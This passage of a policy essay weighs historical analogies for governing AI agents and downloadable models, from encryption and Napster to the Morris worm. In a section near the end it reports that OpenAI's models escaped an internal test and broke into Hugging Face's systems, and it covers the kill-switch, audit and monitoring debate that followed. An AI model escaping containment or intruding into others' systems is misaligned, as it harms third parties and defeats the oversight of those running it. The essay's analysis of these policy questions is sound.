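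That last recommendation matters most for open-source agents, but it is the least convincing, because the conditions that helped the biologists of the 1970s are mostly missing. Vermeer acknowledges that AI researchers have no similar agreement about risk, and that many who signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it. The table also lists genetic engineering as having no military use, which reflects policy in 1975. The Soviet Union later ran a weapons programme, so the biologists' agreement is better evidence about preventing accidents than about preventing deliberate misuse.

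Vermeer concludes that AI is like "all these examples, and none of them". No single precedent fits because AI is not one thing, and even one agent has parts that fall under different precedents.

### An agent's code and its model

| | Agent's code | Model on a company's servers | Model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources to build a rival | Small, since one developer started OpenClaw | Very large | Large to train, small to copy |
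| Physical assets to control | Ordinary computers | Data centres and special chips | The same before release, few afterwards |
| Agreement about risk | Fairly broad on security flaws | Disputed | Disputed |
| Main uses | Private | Mostly private | Mostly private |
| Closest precedent | Encryption | Nuclear technology, in part | Encryption, once released |

The American government has already shown that it can control models on company servers. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), an article by law professor Klonick, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Everyone whose agent relied on those models would have lost access at the same time. Nuclear technology is only a partial precedent because the government owned the early nuclear industry, while private companies built these models.

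Downloadable models limit what such control can achieve. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that they are widely seen as three to six months behind the best company models. Some users can remove the models' safeguards, and withdrawing a model after release is almost impossible. If a government cut off access to the leading company models, people who owned or rented a powerful enough computer might therefore lose only a few months of progress.

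A single rule for all "open-source AI agents" could be enforceable against one user but not against another who runs the same code. Legislators looking for a precedent first need to ask which model the agent calls and where it runs.

### What has little precedent

Some people think AI differs too much from earlier technologies for precedents to be of much use, partly because AI improves while it spreads. Cars and aircraft improved too, but owners had to buy new ones to benefit. An OpenClaw user can get a more capable agent when a company replaces the model behind it, without changing the agent's code. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That length has since grown faster, but even at the older rate, in the two years it might take to write a rule, it would grow about elevenfold.

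A sceptic can reply that phones and web browsers have also improved through updates for years, and that a well-written rule can allow for this. For example, a ban on agents spending their owners' money without authority applies equally to weak and strong agents. Updates are a bigger problem for rules that depend on what agents can do when legislators write them.

Copies of an agent also cost almost nothing, unlike copies of a car. But the same was true of PGP and Napster, so agents are better compared with software than with machines. Running an agent does cost money, which can slow the spread of agents even when nothing slows the spread of their code.

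AI might help to install itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that highly capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. Competition would then push other organizations to adopt them. If this is right, the decades that factories took to reorganize around electricity are a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. OpenClaw's developers already use OpenClaw to build it, which is some early evidence for the argument in software.

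Sceptics reply that most of the delay comes from people. Sarma and colleagues list regulatory approval, liability, opposition from workers and slow physical construction as causes. An agent might install itself on an office computer in minutes, but most IT departments ban such agents by default, and someone has to change that policy. People may also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to measure the effects of AI instead of relying on users' impressions.

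Self-installation is the strongest reason to doubt old estimates of how long a technology takes to spread, but it gives us less reason to doubt what history shows about who has the power to refuse one.

### How analogies influence decisions

An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation notes that people facing something new tend to look for a familiar case from the past. Political scientists have studied what happens when government officials do this. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Officials compared Vietnam with the Korean War, the concessions to Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argued that such analogies helped officials define the problem, judge the stakes and predict whether a policy would work, and were not just used to embellish speeches.

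The comparison with Korea supported sending troops to Vietnam, because troops had kept South Korea from falling. It also supported limiting the bombing of North Vietnam, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memorandum on how Vietnam differed from Korea but did not persuade his colleagues.

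In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught future officials at Harvard, proposed a way to guard against misleading comparisons. They advised officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then to write down how the past case is like the present one and how it differs. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when officials remembered the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but no pandemic followed.

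*AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a tool, a weapon and a new kind of electricity. Maas traces how such comparisons influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems reach politicians, which remedies they consider and how courts interpret the law. Calling AI an "agent", another analogy on the list, draws attention to incentives and to conflicts between employers and the people who act for them. The Ninth Circuit instead treated Perplexity's software as a tool when it decided that the company's customers, not the software, were accessing Amazon.

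In debates over whether to publish powerful AI models, both popular analogies are sometimes poor. One side compares AI to open science, where researchers share their findings. The other compares it to computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair it. Maas objects that some of the weaknesses AI exploits are social and much harder to repair. Administrators could stop the Morris worm by fixing their machines, but nobody has a comparable fix for people's willingness to believe a convincing lie.

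A metaphor on its own may have only a modest effect. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "virus" version were more likely to support measures like those used in public health, but most people in both groups still preferred stricter law enforcement. Metaphors probably matter more when the audience knows little about the subject and has no settled opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead even scientists.

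Critics of an analogy can also get the history wrong. Some people reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because they believe only nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Diplomats had to negotiate it, as they might have to with AI.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the Morris worm

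On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had got out of an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident prompted competing analogies. Although the immediate damage was limited, many people called the incident a "warning shot", according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 5 August Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, called it the most consequential hack since the Morris worm (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026).

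*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) draws advice from Joyce's comparison. It argues that in both cases Americans were lucky to have a domestic accident they could study before a hostile attack. Because the worm led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the essay recommends building up similar groups now, and it warns against banning whole categories of experiments. It also cautions that building such groups takes time, since the wider network of response teams took until about 2005. The institutional response to the worm therefore took five weeks if measured to CERT's official announcement, or 17 years if measured to the wider network.

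The analogy is useful up to a point. The victims of both incidents at first didn't know who was responsible, and a trusted place to share information would have helped them. But the worm struck machines with many different owners, who needed someone to coordinate repairs. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. A duty on OpenAI to monitor its own tests would have addressed the cause more directly, but CERT could not impose duties on anyone.

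Other comparisons led to different remedies. The campaigner Andrea Miotti likened advanced AI models to biological weapons and called again for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut down their systems. One of them, Ted Lieu, said powerful AI could "go rogue".

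Klonick thinks the image of a rogue machine helps the company that built it. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise its products. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its account of the incident made its models sound astonishingly capable. Klonick argues that OpenAI had weakened its own safeguards and contained the test badly, though she doesn't suggest that it staged anything. She therefore thinks Congress should require outside audits, incident reports and liability for harm to others. A kill switch would address a machine that is too powerful, but the evidence pointed to a careless company. She adds that a bad rule can be hard to replace, as with website cookie notices.

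Later reporting supported much of this. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, also blames poor restrictions and thinks journalists accepted the industry's story too quickly.

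Carelessness explains why the models got out, but not why they could then break into another company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied, which is a fair warning to anyone who treats it as an ordinary mistake. Klonick also draws too sharp a contrast with the Kill Switch Act, since the bill includes the incident reports she wants. The company was careless and had also built a dangerous system, so an account of the event should include both.

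The argument soon extended to open-source AI, although the models involved were OpenAI's and nobody could download them. Within days, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the government not to ban downloadable models. Perrigo explains that safety advocates feared what would happen when downloadable models caught up. The Kill Switch Act would not cover a volunteer project, because it applies to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue. The act could still affect OpenClaw's users if a company had to shut down the model their agents call.

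### A short test

Giving up analogies because of these problems would be a mistake. Common-law judges have to decide how a new case resembles old ones, and legislators who refuse to look at history will still have some picture of AI in mind, perhaps from a film. Maas doesn't want people to stop using comparisons either. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he thinks none of the usual terms is strictly right or wrong, but policymakers should choose them carefully. Even a past case that proves nothing can be valuable if it reveals a possibility that nobody had considered.

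Neustadt and May's lists of likenesses and differences are a good start, but any two technologies differ in countless ways. Four questions help to pick out the differences that matter:

- What caused the outcome in the earlier case, and is that cause present now?
- Which difference between the cases would reverse the conclusion?
- Does a precedent chosen by someone who disagrees point the same way?
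- If the comparison includes a number of years, did someone fix the dates in advance and count the technologies that still have no rule?

The comparison between Napster and an AI agent does well on the first three questions. Any agent that calls a company's model shares Napster's weakness, its dependence on central servers, and the conclusion reverses if the user runs the model at home. PGP, which an opponent might cite instead, had no central server, so the government's failure to stop it supports the same explanation. The comparison fails the last question because one case, Napster's closure about two years after its release, is no reason to expect a court to take two years over an AI agent.
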